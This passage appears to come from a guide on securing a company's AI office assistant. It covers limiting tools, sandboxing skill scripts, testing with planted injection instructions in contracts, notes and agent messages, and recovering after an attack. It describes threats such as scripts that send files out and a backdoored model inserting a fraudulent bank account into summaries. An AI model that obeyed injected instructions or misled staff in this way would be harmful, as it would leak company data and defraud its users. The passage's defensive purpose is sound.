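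*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current task, and designing sensitive tools so that users can preview, confirm and reverse their actions. For example, the office assistant doesn't need its expense skill to summarise a contract. The harness could also hold emails to outside recipients for a few minutes so that an employee can cancel them.

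The sandbox for skill scripts should have no network connection and no access to the document store. Otherwise, a malicious script could send a file without using the assistant's email tool, and the recipient rule would never apply.

The company should also keep its file scan and prompt filter, because both take few resources to run and can stop common attacks. A weight scan of the final model is worth running if the company has a trusted original to compare it with, but the company shouldn't give the adapter extra permissions for passing.

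### Testing and repairing the system

The company needs to test these defences together. It could place harmless test instructions in a contract, a saved note and a message from the invoice agent, each asking the assistant to email a dummy file to a test address. Matsuoka recommends recording separately whether the agent recognised the attack, whether it refused, whether an outside control denied the action, and whether the system recovered without loss. Only the last two results are reliable if the model may be compromised. The tests should also include restarts and restored backups, since either may bring a payload back.

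If an attack gets through, Matsuoka advises restricting the agent before looking for the payload. The company would cancel the assistant's credentials, block its outgoing connections, stop automatic forwarding and make shared files read-only. It could then rebuild the model, settings, skills and memory from trusted copies, and restore permissions gradually as the system passes its tests. This order limits further harm even before anyone knows which entry point the attacker used.

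### The risk that remains

The largest remaining risk is false information in work that the assistant is allowed to do, such as a fraudulent bank account number in a summary for the finance director. The number could come from a supplier's email or a backdoored model. Access controls don't block the summary because the finance director has permission to read it, and backups don't help because no files have changed.

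The company has to control this risk when it makes a payment. Before paying a new account, an employee could call the supplier on a number already on file. This protects against one costly error, but checking every date, name and recommendation this way would be impractical. The assistant could still mislead employees in ways no one thinks to check, and employees could still approve a harmful exception to the recipient rule.
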